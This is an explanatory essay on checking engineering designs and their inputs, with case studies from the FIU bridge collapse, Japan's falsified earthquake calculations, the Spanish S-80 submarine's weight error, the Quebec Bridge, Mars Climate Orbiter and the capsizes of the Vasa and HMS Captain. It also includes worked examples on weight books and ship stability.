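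Louis Berger wasn't qualified for the job either. In 2013 the department had turned down its application to work on complex concrete bridges because its engineers hadn't shown the required experience. The department's website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified, and Louis Berger confirmed the listing to FIGG. FIGG didn't ask for the official letter, and the department didn't check its records when the certificates arrived.

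The reviewer blamed the fee after the collapse, but that explanation suits the firm, which had agreed to do the full job for the lower price. Another bidder had asked for only $2,000 more. A reviewer appointed and paid by the state would have had less reason to leave out work, but might also have skipped the joints, because the department's manual didn't expressly require a check of all of them. The NTSB concluded that such a requirement might have prevented the collapse, if a qualified reviewer had followed it.

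Warning signs then appeared in the bridge itself. On 24 February 2018, as workers removed the temporary supports and the span began to carry its own weight, they heard a loud crack and found cracks at the joint. On 10 March the builders moved the span over the road and released the tension in the steel rods inside member 11, as planned. The cracks grew much worse. Concrete often has harmless cracks up to about 0.4 millimetres wide, but some of these were more than 40 times that width.

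MCM sent FIGG photographs of the cracks and asked what to do. FIGG replied on 13 March that it did not see a safety issue, and recommended tightening the rods again. On the morning of 15 March, FIGG's lead engineer inspected the cracks and told a meeting that they looked more significant than in the photographs, but that there was no safety concern. He regarded the tightening as a return to the bridge's earlier condition, so he didn't treat it as a design change that needed independent review. Bolton Perez asked for a review of the repair plan before the work started, but the work went ahead that day.

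The joint had cracked and its upper part had shifted, so the earlier condition no longer existed. Tightening the rods pressed member 11 down onto the deck, but it also pushed the member along the deck with 1.6 times as much force. The span fell at 1:46 that afternoon, just after workers finished tightening the rods, while traffic waited at a red light underneath. Six people died and ten were injured.

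The university, the builder, the inspector and the state all knew about the cracks, and none of them closed the road. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought each had reasoned that it must be safe because the lead engineer said so. That left the judgement to the person whose calculation was wrong, and who found it hardest to see the cracks as evidence against it.

A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers commented on the findings in ASCE's *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse* and stressed the need to define roles and responsibilities. The committee did not investigate the failure itself. Florida changed its law in 2019 to require the transportation department to review the plans of any transportation project on, over or under its land.

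### Japan's falsified earthquake calculations

The Florida engineers made honest mistakes, but checkers in Japan faced deliberate deception. In November 2005 the government revealed that Hidetsugu Aneha, an architect who did structural calculations for other firms, had falsified them for apartment blocks and hotels. The total eventually reached about a hundred buildings. Some had less than half the earthquake resistance the law required, and residents had to leave their homes. A court later sentenced Aneha to five years in prison.

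Since 1999, Japan had allowed private companies to approve building plans, a job only local officials had done before. The developer chose and paid the company, which gave the company a reason to be quick. One such company, eHomes, approved many of Aneha's designs. He had used a government-certified program but entered earthquake forces that were too low, then combined pages from that run with pages showing the correct forces. The certification made the long printout look trustworthy, and the examiners did not rerun the calculation.

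Competition for customers can't be the whole explanation, because local government officials, who had no customers to lose, also approved some of the falsified designs. They too were reading the designer's printout. Anyone who entered the building's dimensions and the legal earthquake forces into the same program would have got results that didn't match the printout. An independent calculation protects against fraud as well as error because the checker doesn't have to trust the designer's document.

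From June 2007 Japan required a second review of the structural calculations for larger buildings, by specialists working for the prefecture or a body it designated. Reviewers were scarce and the procedures unfamiliar, so permits took much longer to issue. Builders started almost a fifth fewer homes in 2007 than in 2006, and builders and economists attributed much of the fall to the new rules. The delays cost builders far more than the reviewers' fees did.

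### The Bangkok audit office

On 28 March 2025 an earthquake centred in Myanmar brought down the unfinished headquarters of Thailand's State Audit Office in Bangkok and killed at least 92 people. No other building in Thailand collapsed completely. Forum Architect and Meinhardt (Thailand) designed the tower, and the PKW joint venture supervised the project, according to The Nation's *One year on, no accountability in 2.1bn-baht audit office collapse* (2026). Italian-Thai Development and China Railway No. 10 were building the tower.

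In June 2025 the prime minister announced the investigators' findings. The collapse began on the first four floors, where the earthquake broke the load-bearing walls. The concrete in those walls was too weak, some reinforcing bars were not anchored deeply enough, and the design did not meet the legal requirements.

The rules required more than one approval. Khaosod English's *Luxury Redesign Under Scrutiny in Fatal Bangkok Building Collapse* (2025) reports that a senior engineer had to endorse any structural revision. An engineer from PKW also had to validate the certified design before it went to the contractors. Fulcrum's *Thai State Audit Office Has Only Itself to Blame for Tragic Collapse* reports nine design changes. One of them thinned the core wall around the lifts from 30 centimetres to 25, removing a sixth of its cross-section. The four official findings don't list the thinner wall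 as a separate cause.

They also don't identify who checked the original calculations, or whether anyone recalculated the building after the changes. Investigators concluded that the builders had not followed some of the officially approved plans, according to Euronews' *Dezenas de acusados no caso do desabamento de um edifício na Tailândia* (2025), so even a sound approval might not have covered the building as built. Prosecutors charged 23 people and companies, and the charges include forgery. Several of the accused have denied wrongdoing. In November 2026 a court jailed a China Railway director for breaking the law on foreign ownership, but the trial over the collapse was still hearing witnesses, as The Thaiger's *Chinese director, Thai nominees jailed in SAO building collapse case* reports. It is still unknown whether the people responsible for approving the illegal design missed its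 faults, never looked for them or never really signed.

### Whether a qualified firm needs outside proof

*Qualifications and Internal Checks versus Independent Proof of Structural Design* (2017), by a German checking engineer, describes an intense debate among European engineers about how far a competent firm's internal checks can replace a third party's, and whether better-qualified engineers would make errors unlikely or harmless.

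There is a good case for internal checks. Colleagues understand the project, can review it several times and can correct mistakes early, whereas an outside reviewer often arrives when the drawings are nearly finished. The firm also has a reason to check carefully, since errors can damage its reputation and raise its insurance premiums. An outside check may do harm if the designers take less care because they expect someone else to check their work. Japan's experience suggests that when a government requires outside checks for every ordinary building, there can be too few qualified reviewers to keep up.

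One reason for outside checking is that almost every structure is a prototype. *Checking of structural safety* (2016), which discusses three large projects, gives this as the reason industrial quality management is inadequate, and emphasises the reviewer's technical and economic independence. Better qualifications help only to a limited extent. FIGG's lead engineer was experienced, and in de Haan and colleagues' simulation, experience made little difference to the number of faulty beam designs.

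*Practical examples of successful design review* (Brehm, Wetzel and colleagues, 2019) calls design review the most effective way to remove human error from the design process. Its evidence is a set of reviews that worked. These show what a good reviewer can find, but not how often reviewers miss errors or whether an internal team would have found the same ones more cheaply. Several of the people who argue for outside checks also make their living from them. They may still be right, but a comparison of similar projects with and without an outside check would be more convincing than examples from either side.

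The internal and outside checks both failed on the Florida bridge, so the case doesn't settle which kind is better. It does suggest when an outside check is worth paying for. An office that has designed forty ordinary footbridges can probably rely on a separate internal team to check the next one. For a one-of-a-kind bridge over a busy road, with no second path for the load, the owner has good reason to hire the outside firm directly and require in the contract that it calculate every joint at every stage of construction.

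## Checking the inputs: weights, loads, units and assumptions

Engineers need to check the inputs before they check the calculation. If the footbridge's designer and checker both take the deck weight from the wrong brochure, a correct recalculation will reproduce the designer's wrong answer, and people will trust that answer more because it has been checked.

### Tracing each number to its source

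The checker lists every input to the calculation and traces it to its source. For the footbridge deck, the checker finds out which deck the council has ordered, gets the supplier's data sheet and, if a panel already exists, has the workshop weigh it. At 2.5 kilonewtons per square metre, a panel 2 metres by 1 metre should weigh about 500 kilograms.

Every number also needs its unit beside it, including in spreadsheets and in files that pass between programs. A cell containing only "250" could mean kilograms or pounds, and anyone who reads pounds as kilograms overstates the weight by a factor of 2.2.

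The checker then compares the totals with those of a similar existing design. If the footbridge comes to 20 tonnes and a neighbouring town's bridge of the same type and size weighs 30, something may have been left out, and somebody should explain the difference before anyone looks at the joints.

Some inputs have to start as guesses. A designer must know a bridge's weight to work out how much steel it needs, but the weight depends on the amount of steel. The designer therefore assumes a weight, sizes the parts, adds up what they weigh, and repeats the process with the new total until the assumed and calculated weights agree. The list of assumptions should record who will replace each guess with a real figure, and when.

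Nobody can trace hundreds of inputs with equal care, so the checker changes them one at a time to see which ones matter most. Each footbridge rod has a capacity of about 55 kilonewtons and a demand of 30, a ratio of 1.84. Making one input 10% worse lowers the ratio as follows:

| Change | Capacity ÷ demand |
|---|---|
| Deck 10% heavier | 1.78 |
| Crowd 10% heavier | 1.73 |
| Rods 10% further apart | 1.68 |
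| Steel 10% weaker | 1.66 |
| Rods 10% thinner | 1.49 |

The diameter matters most because capacity depends on its square. But a checker can measure the rod to a fraction of a millimetre, whereas a weight taken from the wrong deck's brochure could be wrong by half. A deck 50% heavier than assumed would lower the ratio to 1.58, so the checker should spend more time on the deck's weight than one would expect from the table.

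### The weight book

Shipyards track a vessel's weight in a weight book, which has a line for every item from hull plates to cables. The first figure on each line is an estimate, often based on an earlier ship. Once drawings exist, someone calculates the item's mass from its dimensions and material, and when the item arrives, the yard weighs it. The book also records where each item sits, because weight placed high in a ship makes it less stable.

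The total matters most for a submarine. A surface ship that comes out too heavy floats deeper, but a submerged submarine that weighs more than the water it displaces sinks, unless it gets rid of some weight or moves fast enough for its fins to hold it up. An invented submarine with a hull volume of 2,000 cubic metres displaces 2,050 tonnes of seawater, at 1.025 tonnes per cubic metre. Partway through the design, its weight book might look like this, in tonnes:

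| Item | Estimated | Calculated | Weighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull structure | 900 | 925 | |
| Engines and motor | 310 | 318 | 321 |
| Battery | 240 | 244 | 246 |
| Pipes, cables and equipment | 420 | 448 | |
| Ballast and trimming water | 80 | | |

The estimates add up to 1,950 tonnes, which leaves a margin of 100 tonnes for growth and forgotten items. The latest figures total 2,020 tonnes, so 70 tonnes of the margin have gone. The remaining 30 tonnes may be plenty if the boat is nearly finished. But if only 60% of the design is complete, growth at the same rate would reach about 117 tonnes by completion, and the boat would be too heavy. The designers need to make that projection while they can still choose a lighter engine or a longer hull.

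### Spain's S-80 submarines

In 2004 Spain began its S-80 programme, for which the state-owned shipyard Navantia would build four submarines. In 2012 engineers found a deviation of just over 100 tonnes in the weight book, according to the defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa (2021). Ships Monthly's *More pain in Spain* gives an excess of at least 75 tonnes, Naval Technology up to 100, and The Maritime Executive's *New Spanish Sub is Too Big to Berth at Home Port* about 125. The ministry's figure is probably the best, since it comes from the customer and refers to the weight book itself.

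The original design displaced about 2,200 tonnes, so the excess was under 5%. The footbridge rod could tolerate an error many times larger, but a submarine can tolerate only as much excess weight as its weight margin allows. Officials feared the boat would be unable to surface after a dive. Navantia halted work on all four submarines, the first of which, the *Isaac Peral*, was nearly complete.

The best-known explanation is that someone put a decimal point in the wrong place. It comes from Rafael Bardají, who had recently left the defence ministry, where he directed the Office of Strategic Assessment. In a 2013 Associated Press story carried by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, he said Navantia had told defence officials about the mistake, that somebody had "apparently" made it at the very beginning, and that nobody had reviewed the calculations. The Maritime Executive and the BBC's *Spain's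 new submarine 'too big for its dock'* repeat the claim but attribute it to a former official, so they add no independent support.

The ministry replied that the challenges of such programmes are "much more than simple calculations". According to Ships Monthly, Navantia blamed "meddling" by unqualified people. A decimal error is possible, since entering an item of 111 tonnes as 11.1 would hide almost exactly 100 tonnes. But that item would make up a twentieth of the boat, and a reviewer should have noticed that it was missing. Many small increases could also produce the same total. Bardají was in a position to hear what Navantia said, but his account is second-hand and doesn't establish the cause.

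The running total in the weight book was the signal in this case. Neither the magazine nor the press reports explain why nobody acted on it until the first boat was nearly built. Engineers may have entered a wrong figure early on, failed to update the estimates, or seen the total rise and hoped to save weight later.

The S-80 was also harder than usual to compare with an earlier boat, because it was Spain's first submarine design (McDermott, 2013, *EB Gets Contract To Help Lighten Spanish Sub*). Spain hired Electric Boat, which builds the US Navy's nuclear submarines, to review the project and give technical help for almost three years under a contract worth up to $14 million. The ministry approved the modified design in July 2016, according to Altair's *Zatwierdzono zmodyfikowany projekt S-80* (2016).

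Navantia could have trimmed weight, but Bardají said the navy didn't want to give up equipment such as the combat system. The yard lengthened the hull instead, from 71 metres to 81. The hull is 7.3 metres in diameter, so each extra metre displaces about 43 tonnes of seawater. Offsetting an excess of 100 tonnes would take at least 2.3 metres of extra hull, and more in practice because the added section has its own weight. Ten metres is much more than that, so the redesign probably restored some margin and made room for other changes. The planned crew, for example, grew from 32 to 40.

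In 2013 the newspaper El Mundo estimated that correcting the design would cost €530 million, on a contract of €2.2 billion (Tallantyre, 2013, *€530m bill for Spain's 'sinking submarines'*). By 2018 the cost per boat had almost doubled to nearly €1 billion, according to El País figures cited by the BBC. The weight error doesn't account for all of this. Bardají said that the air-independent propulsion system, which lets a submarine generate electricity without surfacing for air, could run for only one week instead of the intended 28 days.

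The Maritime Executive reports that the lengthened boats were about nine feet too long for their berths at Cartagena and that enlarging the berths would cost around $20 million. The navy replied that it had already planned to modernise the docks.

Navantia delivered the *Isaac Peral* on 30 November 2023, eight years after the original date. Alcolea's *La Armada reúne por primera vez en el mar* (2026) reports that the boat was fully operational by August 2026. El Cronista's *La Armada recibirá el nuevo submarino S-82 "Narciso Monturiol"* reports that the second boat made its first static dive in July 2026, partly to test its ballast tanks and stability. El Español's *Navantia entregará el submarino S-82 'Narciso Monturiol' a la Armada* (2026) gives the second boat's delivery date as 10 December 2026, two and a half years later than the ministry planned in 2021. Navantia intends to float the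 third boat in mid-2027 and deliver it in 2028. The first two will get their air-independent propulsion only at their first major refit.

### The Quebec Bridge

The Phoenix Bridge Company, which designed and built the Quebec Bridge, kept no running record of calculated weights to compare with the weights it had assumed. The railway bridge was to cross the St Lawrence with a main span of 1,800 feet (549 metres), longer than any other at the time. The half under construction collapsed on 29 August 1907, killing 75 workers (Griggs, 2016, *Quebec Bridge, part 2*).

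The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) attributed the collapse to the defective design of the lower chords, the large compression members along the bottom of the bridge. The commission also found a "grave error" in the assumed weight of the bridge. This error hastened the disaster and would have been reason enough to condemn the bridge even if the chords had been stronger. In April 1904 Peter Szlapka, Phoenix's designing engineer, told the owner that the bridge would weigh at most 62.7 million pounds (about 28,400 tonnes). The actual weight, based on the finished pieces, was 74.1 million pounds, 18% more.

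Theodore Cooper, the owner's consulting engineer, had lengthened the main span from 1,600 feet. *Construction History*, an article from ENR, says he did this to bring the piers closer to shore. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*, an engineering paper, faults him for not having the weight recalculated after that change. The Royal Commission places the decisive failure later. The owner's directors had ordered plans for the longer span in 1900, and Szlapka's weights date from 1904. Szlapka should have kept recalculating them as the drawings fixed the size of each part, until the assumed and calculated weights agreed. The commissioners accepted that designers of ordinary bridges could sometimes skip this step because they had experience to rely on, but nobody had experience with a bridge like this one.

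Cooper checked the weights in 1904. He asked Szlapka whether his men had estimated them carefully, then added up the loads and confirmed that they covered Szlapka's estimate for the whole structure. Both figures came from the same office, so their agreement was weak evidence of the bridge's real weight.

A better check became possible early in 1905. The drawings of the anchor arm, the part of the bridge between the shore and the main pier, were almost complete, and anyone could have calculated its weight to within about 2%. Little steel had gone through the workshop, and site construction had not begun. Phoenix did calculate the weights of its heaviest pieces, because the railways needed them to plan transport, and later compared calculated weights with shipping weights. But there is no evidence that anyone compared either set of weights with the loads in the strength calculation.

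Cooper learned of the error from an inspector's report on the steel, dated 1 February 1906. By then the workshop had finished the anchor arm, and part of it was standing. Cooper estimated that the extra weight raised the stresses by 7% to 10%, decided that the bridge was still safe and let the work continue. But he had already approved stresses higher than any in established practice, so the bridge had a smaller safety margin than an ordinary one.

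The commissioners blamed the missed recalculation partly on pressure of work and partly on Szlapka's confidence in his own figures, which Cooper shared. Cooper was nearly seventy and in poor health. He paid his assistants out of an inadequate salary and did detailed work that a junior could have done, so he had no time to examine the data behind the design. In 1903 the government's chief engineer for railways had wanted to hire a bridge engineer to examine the drawings. Cooper objected that this "puts me in the position of a subordinate, which I cannot accept", and the government dropped the plan.

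### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the planet's weather. During the nine-month flight, spinning wheels inside the spacecraft kept it pointing the right way, and small thrusters fired occasionally to slow the wheels down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. To correct for this, the navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory needed to know the impulse of each firing, which is the thrusters' force multiplied by how long they fired.

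The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators took the impulse of each thruster firing from a file produced by software on the ground. The specification required newton-seconds, but the software gave pound-force seconds, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). A pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so a firing of 4.45 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 1. The navigators read that as 1 newton-second, so they allowed for less than a quarter of the push. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, so the small errors added up.

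The navigators could have noticed the error months before arrival. They began using the file in April 1999, after four months of formatting problems, and within a week it was apparent that the figures understated the effect of the firings. The spacecraft's own computer also calculated the velocity changes, in the correct units, and sent them to Earth. Comparing these with the tracking data might have revealed the error early, but the navigators didn't know until long after launch that the spacecraft was sending them.

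The error was hard to measure from Earth because most of the thrust acted sideways. Doppler tracking, which measures the change in a signal's frequency caused by motion, detects only movement towards or away from the observer. Even so, as the spacecraft approached Mars, calculations that used only Doppler data consistently put its path closer to the planet than the other methods did.

The navigators discussed the discrepancies by e-mail instead of reporting them through the project's formal anomaly system, so nobody had to resolve them. Their small team was running three missions at once. The team had joined shortly before launch, had taken no part in testing the ground software, and assumed that the orbiter was much like an earlier spacecraft. Before launch, neither the programmers nor the testers had properly used the specification that set the units, according to NASA's *Lost In Translation*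 (2009). The investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the software from end to end.

The last planned course correction, on 15 September, aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. Over the following week the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before the spacecraft was due to enter orbit, to as little as 110. The orbiter could survive an approach as low as about 80 kilometres. The team discussed an emergency correction but had not prepared one, and the spacecraft's automatic sequence for entering orbit left no time for it. Later calculations with the correct units put the closest approach at 57 kilometres.

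NASA lost contact on 23 September. Four days later the navigators discussed the discrepancies with the spacecraft's engineers, and within two more days the project team found the wrong units.

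## Verifying a ship's stability, from the calculation to the inclining test

A ship's stability calculation predicts whether the ship will come upright again after wind, waves or a shifting load tilts it. The calculation needs the ship's weight and the height of each item, which a shipyard knows if it keeps its weight book properly. Unlike most calculations for one-off structures, the yard can check this one on the real ship without breaking anything, by tilting the floating ship slightly and measuring what happens. But the test covers only small angles, and some ships that behaved well at small angles have capsized.

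### How a floating hull rights itself

Two forces act on a floating ship. Its weight pulls down through the centre of gravity, G, the average position of the weight of the ship and everything on board. The water pushes up through the centre of buoyancy, B, the centre of the underwater part of the hull. When the ship floats upright, the two forces act along the same vertical line.

When the ship heels, or tilts sideways, G stays in the same place in the ship as long as nothing on board moves. But more of the hull is under water on the low side, so B moves towards that side. The two forces no longer line up, so together they turn the ship.

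They turn it upright only if G is low enough. A vertical line drawn up through the new position of B crosses the ship's centreline at a point called the metacentre, M, which hardly moves while the heel is small. If M is above G, the ship comes back. If G is above M, the ship tips further. The distance from G up to M is the metacentric height, GM. Naval architects calculate it from heights above the keel, K:

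GM = KB + BM − KG

- KB is the height of the centre of buoyancy above the keel.
- BM is the distance from the centre of buoyancy up to the metacentre. It equals I/V, where V is the underwater volume and I is the second moment of area of the waterplane, the shape that the hull cuts in the water's surface. For a rectangle, I is length × breadth³ ÷ 12.
- KG is the height of the centre of gravity above the keel. To find it, someone multiplies the weight of every item by its height, adds up the results and divides by the total weight.

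The hull's shape, which the designers know well, determines KB and BM. KG depends on thousands of separate weight and height entries, so it is usually the least certain of the three.

### A barge with a missing crane

Take an invented barge shaped like a box, 50 metres long and 10 metres wide, floating in sea water at a draught of 2.5 metres, meaning that its keel is 2.5 metres below the surface. It displaces 50 × 10 × 2.5 = 1,250 cubic metres of water, which weigh 1,281 tonnes at 1.025 tonnes per cubic metre. The barge weighs the same. Its stability follows in four steps:

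- KB is half the draught, 1.25 metres.
- BM is (50 × 10³ ÷ 12) ÷ 1,250, or 3.33 metres.
- KG is 3.60 metres, according to the weight book.
- GM is 1.25 + 3.33 − 3.60, or 0.98 metres.

Now suppose that nobody entered the deck crane in the weight book. The crane weighs 60 tonnes, and its centre of gravity is 9 metres above the keel. With the crane included, the figures change as follows:

| | Without the crane | With the crane |
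|---|---|---|
| Displacement (tonnes) | 1,281 | 1,341 |
| Draught (metres) | 2.50 | 2.62 |
| KB (metres) | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| BM (metres) | 3.33 | 3.18 |
| KG (metres) | 3.60 | 3.84 |
| GM (metres) | 0.98 | 0.65 |

The omitted weight is less than 5% of the barge's weight, but including it reduces the metacentric height (GM) by a third, mostly because it raises KG. GM is a fairly small difference between two larger numbers, so a modest error in either can change it a great deal.

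The height of the forgotten item matters as much as its weight. If the yard had forgotten 60 tonnes of pumps mounted half a metre above the keel, the true GM would be 1.03 metres, slightly better than the calculated figure. A checker who compares only total weights would treat the two omissions as equally serious.

Correcting the problem after launch is awkward. Adding 100 tonnes of ballast, also half a metre above the keel, raises GM only from 0.65 to 0.76 metres and makes the barge float another 20 centimetres deeper. A wider hull would have helped far more, because BM depends heavily on breadth, but widening a finished hull is expensive. At the original weight and KG, a barge 11 metres wide would have a GM of 1.97 metres, twice that of the 10-metre barge.

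### Tilting the real ship

A checker who repeats the calculation from the same weight book will get 0.98 metres again. To find the missing crane, the yard carries out an inclining test. It moves a known weight, w, a known distance, d, across the deck and measures the angle of heel, θ. With the ship's displacement written as Δ, the formula is:

tan θ = (w × d) ÷ (Δ × GM)

Moving the weight shifts the whole ship's centre of gravity sideways by w × d ÷ Δ. The ship then heels until G is again directly below M, so the tangent of the heel angle is that shift divided by GM.

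Suppose the yard moves 5 tonnes across 8 metres of the barge's deck. Using the calculated figures, the tangent of the heel angle is 40 ÷ (1,281 × 0.98), which means a heel of 1.8°. The real barge heels 2.6° because it is less stable than calculated. A 3-metre pendulum hanging from a beam inside the hull would swing about 14 centimetres instead of the expected 9.5.

The result also helps the yard find the missing weight. The barge is floating 12 centimetres too deep, which means it is 60 tonnes too heavy. The naval architect works out from the measured heel that GM is 0.65 metres, subtracts this from the height of the metacentre and gets a KG of 3.84 metres. An extra 60 tonnes can raise KG that far only if its centre is about 9 metres above the keel, so the crane is the most likely source.

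The test team moves the weights several times, to both sides, and plots the tangent of the heel angle against w × d. The points should form a straight line. A point well off the line suggests that a mooring rope pulled tight, a gust caught the ship or somebody misread the pendulum.

Payne, Goddard and colleagues, in *Bringing the Naval Inclining Experiment into the 21st Century*, describe why accurate readings are hard to get. Testers commonly read draught marks to within about a centimetre, which corresponds to 5 tonnes on the barge. The marks themselves are sometimes in the wrong place. Wind and passing vessels disturb the pendulum, and the reading can depend on how the observer sits in front of it. With a 3-metre pendulum and a heel of 2°, misreading the pendulum by 2 millimetres changes the measured angle by 1.9%.

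Partly filled tanks can cause larger errors, because the liquid runs to the low side as the ship heels and makes it seem less stable. A half-full freshwater tank on the barge, 10 metres long and 8 metres wide, would reduce the measured GM by about 32 centimetres, half the barge's GM. Testers record the level in every tank and add the calculated reduction back to the measured GM. If they record that tank as half full when it is completely full and its water can't move, they overstate the GM by 32 centimetres.

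The test also measures the ship only as it floats that day, with scaffolding, tools and workers aboard and perhaps some equipment still on the quay. The naval architect has to subtract what will be removed and add what is still to be installed, using estimated weights and heights. If everyone has forgotten an item that is not yet installed, it will be missing from both the calculation and the test.

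British naval guidance uses a heel of about 2° as a compromise. A larger angle is easier to measure, but the usual formula assumes that M stays still, which becomes less true as the ship heels further. The barge's 2.6° exceeds this limit, so a naval team would have continued with a smaller weight.

Payne and colleagues recalculated 36 past tests on four naval vessels with two newer methods that account for the hull's shape at each angle of heel. These methods allow a larger heel, which reduces the reading error. The calculated height of the centre of gravity often changed by more than 5 millimetres, and for one vessel it fell by 10 millimetres on average. Those differences matter for a ship close to its limit, but the crane raised the barge's centre of gravity by 24 centimetres, and even an ordinary test should reveal an omission that large.

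The newer methods depend more on the computer model of the hull, and Payne and colleagues say that such models often differ from the ships in service. The older method also takes the height of the metacentre from the calculated hull shape. A careful inclining test is good evidence of GM, but if the hull model is wrong, the KG that the yard derives from the test will also be wrong.

### Two barges with the same test result

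GM describes how strongly a ship resists the first few degrees of heel. For larger angles, naval architects calculate the righting lever, GZ, which is the horizontal distance between the lines along which weight and buoyancy act. The righting moment, which turns the ship upright, is the displacement multiplied by GZ. As the angle of heel increases, GZ usually rises to a peak and then falls. It reaches zero at the angle of vanishing stability, and a ship that heels beyond this angle capsizes.

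The shape of the curve depends heavily on freeboard, the height of the deck edge above the water. While the deck edge stays above water, each further degree of heel submerges more of the low side and moves B further out. Once the edge goes under, none of that side is left to submerge, and the righting lever soon stops growing.

Suppose two barges both have the crane, the same weight, the same centre of gravity and a GM of 0.65 metres. Both are sealed, so no water can get in. One has a freeboard of 1 metre and the other of 2 metres. Their righting levers, in metres, are:

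| Heel | Freeboard 1 m | Freeboard 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10° | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20° | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 30° | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| 40° | −0.45 | 0.26 |
| 50° | −0.80 | −0.06 |

The deck edge of the lower barge goes under at about 11° of heel. Its righting lever peaks at 0.16 metres near 14° and vanishes between 24° and 25°. The deck edge of the higher barge goes under at about 22°, and its stability vanishes at about 48°. An inclining test would give the same result for both, a heel of 2.6°.

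Real ships also have hatches, vents and doors. The downflooding angle is the angle at which water starts to pour in through one of these openings. A ship can sink after reaching it even if the curve for a sealed hull shows it should have come upright.

### The Vasa

Swedish shipwrights had none of these formulas when they built the warship *Vasa* in the 1620s. The master shipwright, Henrik Hybertsson, had built several successful warships, but none with the *Vasa*'s size and armament. According to the Vasa Museum in Stockholm, large new warships were often unstable then when they entered service. Shipyards knew ways to correct this, such as changing the guns, adding planking at the waterline or removing a deck.

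In about the second week of July 1628, a month before the ship sailed, Captain Söfring Hansson arranged a stability test as a demonstration for Vice Admiral Klas Fleming. Thirty men ran back and forth across the upper deck. After a few runs the ship was heeling so badly that people feared it would capsize at the quay, and they stopped the test.

This was a crude inclining test, with the men as the moving weight. Thirty men of 70 kilograms weigh about 2 tonnes. If they walked 8 metres across the invented barge's deck and stood still, they would change its heel by only about 1°. Running in time with a ship's roll can build up much larger angles, so nobody can calculate the *Vasa*'s GM from the story. But a large warship that thirty men could bring close to capsizing was plainly too unstable to sail.

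Jöran Matsson, the ship's master, later testified that he heard Fleming say "If only His Majesty were at home!" King Gustav II Adolf was with his army in Prussia and pressing for the ship, and Fleming didn't report the result to him. According to the Vasa Museum's *Blame game*, Fleming ordered the *Vasa* to sea even though he had seen how unstable it was.

On 10 August the ship set four of its ten sails in a light wind. One gust heeled it to port, and it slowly recovered. A stronger gust heeled it so far that water poured in through the open gunports on the lower gundeck. It sank within minutes, about a kilometre into its first voyage, and about 30 people died. According to one of the museum's accounts, the ship would not have sunk if the crew had closed the gunports, but according to the other, it might have survived long enough to be rebuilt. The second, more cautious claim is easier to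 defend, because a ship that heeled in so little wind might have capsized in the next strong gust.

At the inquest, according to the Vasa Museum, Matsson said he had stowed 120 tons of stone as deep in the ship as it should go. Hein Jacobsson, who took over from Hybertsson, said he had followed the design approved by the king, except that he had widened the ship by about 40 centimetres. Widening was the right kind of remedy, but 40 centimetres wasn't enough. A panel of captains and shipwrights concluded that the ship had too little "belly" to carry its high, heavy upper part, which in modern terms means that KG was too high for the hull's metacentre. The inquest ended without anyone being punished.

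### HMS Captain

By 1870 British naval architects could calculate stability, but no one calculated the metacentric height of HMS *Captain* before it was built. Naval Gazing's *HMS Captain Part 2* (2021) describes the ship as the project of Cowper Coles, a naval officer who had pioneered gun turrets and won strong public and political support. He wanted a low hull, which would be a small target, and a full set of masts and sails. The shipbuilder Laird built the *Captain* to his ideas.

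Edward Reed, the navy's Chief Constructor, objected because he thought it dangerous to combine low freeboard with a large spread of sail. He had nothing against turrets themselves. pdavis.nl's *The loss of HMS Captain in 1870*, a collection of reports from The Times, includes a speech he gave after the sinking. He argued that if two ships were identical except for the height of their sides, the lower one would be lost in weather that the other survived. The two barges also differ only in the height of their sides.

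The finished ship was also much too heavy. Admiral George Elliot, a friend of Coles, wrote to The Times that the displacement was 800 tons out. A questioner at the court martial assumed that the ship floated about 2 feet 6 inches (76 centimetres) deeper than the designers had intended. That extra depth reduced the already low freeboard by the same amount.

Elliot blamed the loss on construction errors and thought a wider or more lightly rigged *Captain* would have been safe. Reed had already argued in his speech that nobody could build another *Captain* without its faults, because the danger came from combining low sides with a large spread of sail. They disagreed less about the physics than this suggests, since Reed agreed in a later letter that the ship should have been wider, though a wider hull would have been slower. The ship's excess weight made Reed's objection more serious by further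 reducing the freeboard.

Laird asked for an inclining test, and the navy carried one out in late July 1870. According to Naval Gazing, a constructor named Barnes had to calculate the results by hand, which took nearly a month. They were therefore not ready until late August, after the *Captain* had sailed on 4 August with Coles aboard.

The *Captain*'s calculated righting moment was greatest at a heel of about 21° and fell to zero at about 54°. Reed's *Monarch*, a turret ship with higher sides, had its greatest righting lever at around 40°. According to Naval Gazing, the *Captain*'s test results didn't alarm anyone.

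The navy's constructors could have known the ship's limits about two weeks before it sank, but there is no sign that the results reached the fleet in that time. Admiral Alexander Milne, who took command of the combined squadrons on 17 August and sailed alongside the *Captain*, told the court martial that the only papers he had received about it were another admiral's report on how it performed at sea. He had no plans from the Admiralty or the builders, and did not know whether Coles or the ship's captain, Hugh Burgoyne, had any such information or how well they understood the theory of stability.

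Milne had gone aboard on 6 September for a sailing trial off Cape Finisterre. He saw the ship heel by 12½° on average and several times by 14°, which put the deck edge level with the sea. Water up to 2 feet deep washed against the after turret. He told Coles that he couldn't reconcile himself to this. Coles said there was "not the slightest danger" and that the water could safely come 8 to 10 feet over the deck.

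The angle of heel alone wouldn't have shown that Coles was wrong. The frigate *Inconstant* heeled 15½° in the same trial, further than the *Captain*, and survived the following night. The *Captain*'s behaviour in earlier bad weather didn't prove much either. The admiral whose report Milne had received called it "very easy in a seaway", and its officers had complete confidence in it. But a ship with a small GM can feel comfortable because it rolls slowly, and the crew can't judge from that how much righting moment remains at 25° or 30°.

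A gale rose that night, and soon after midnight a heavy squall rolled the *Captain* over. Nearly 500 men died, including Coles, and 18 survived. The other ten ships in the fleet stayed afloat. Milne said that a ship with proper stability for its size would have lost its topsails before it capsized. Coles had insisted on strong iron masts and heavy spars, so the rigging held and kept transferring the wind's force to the hull.

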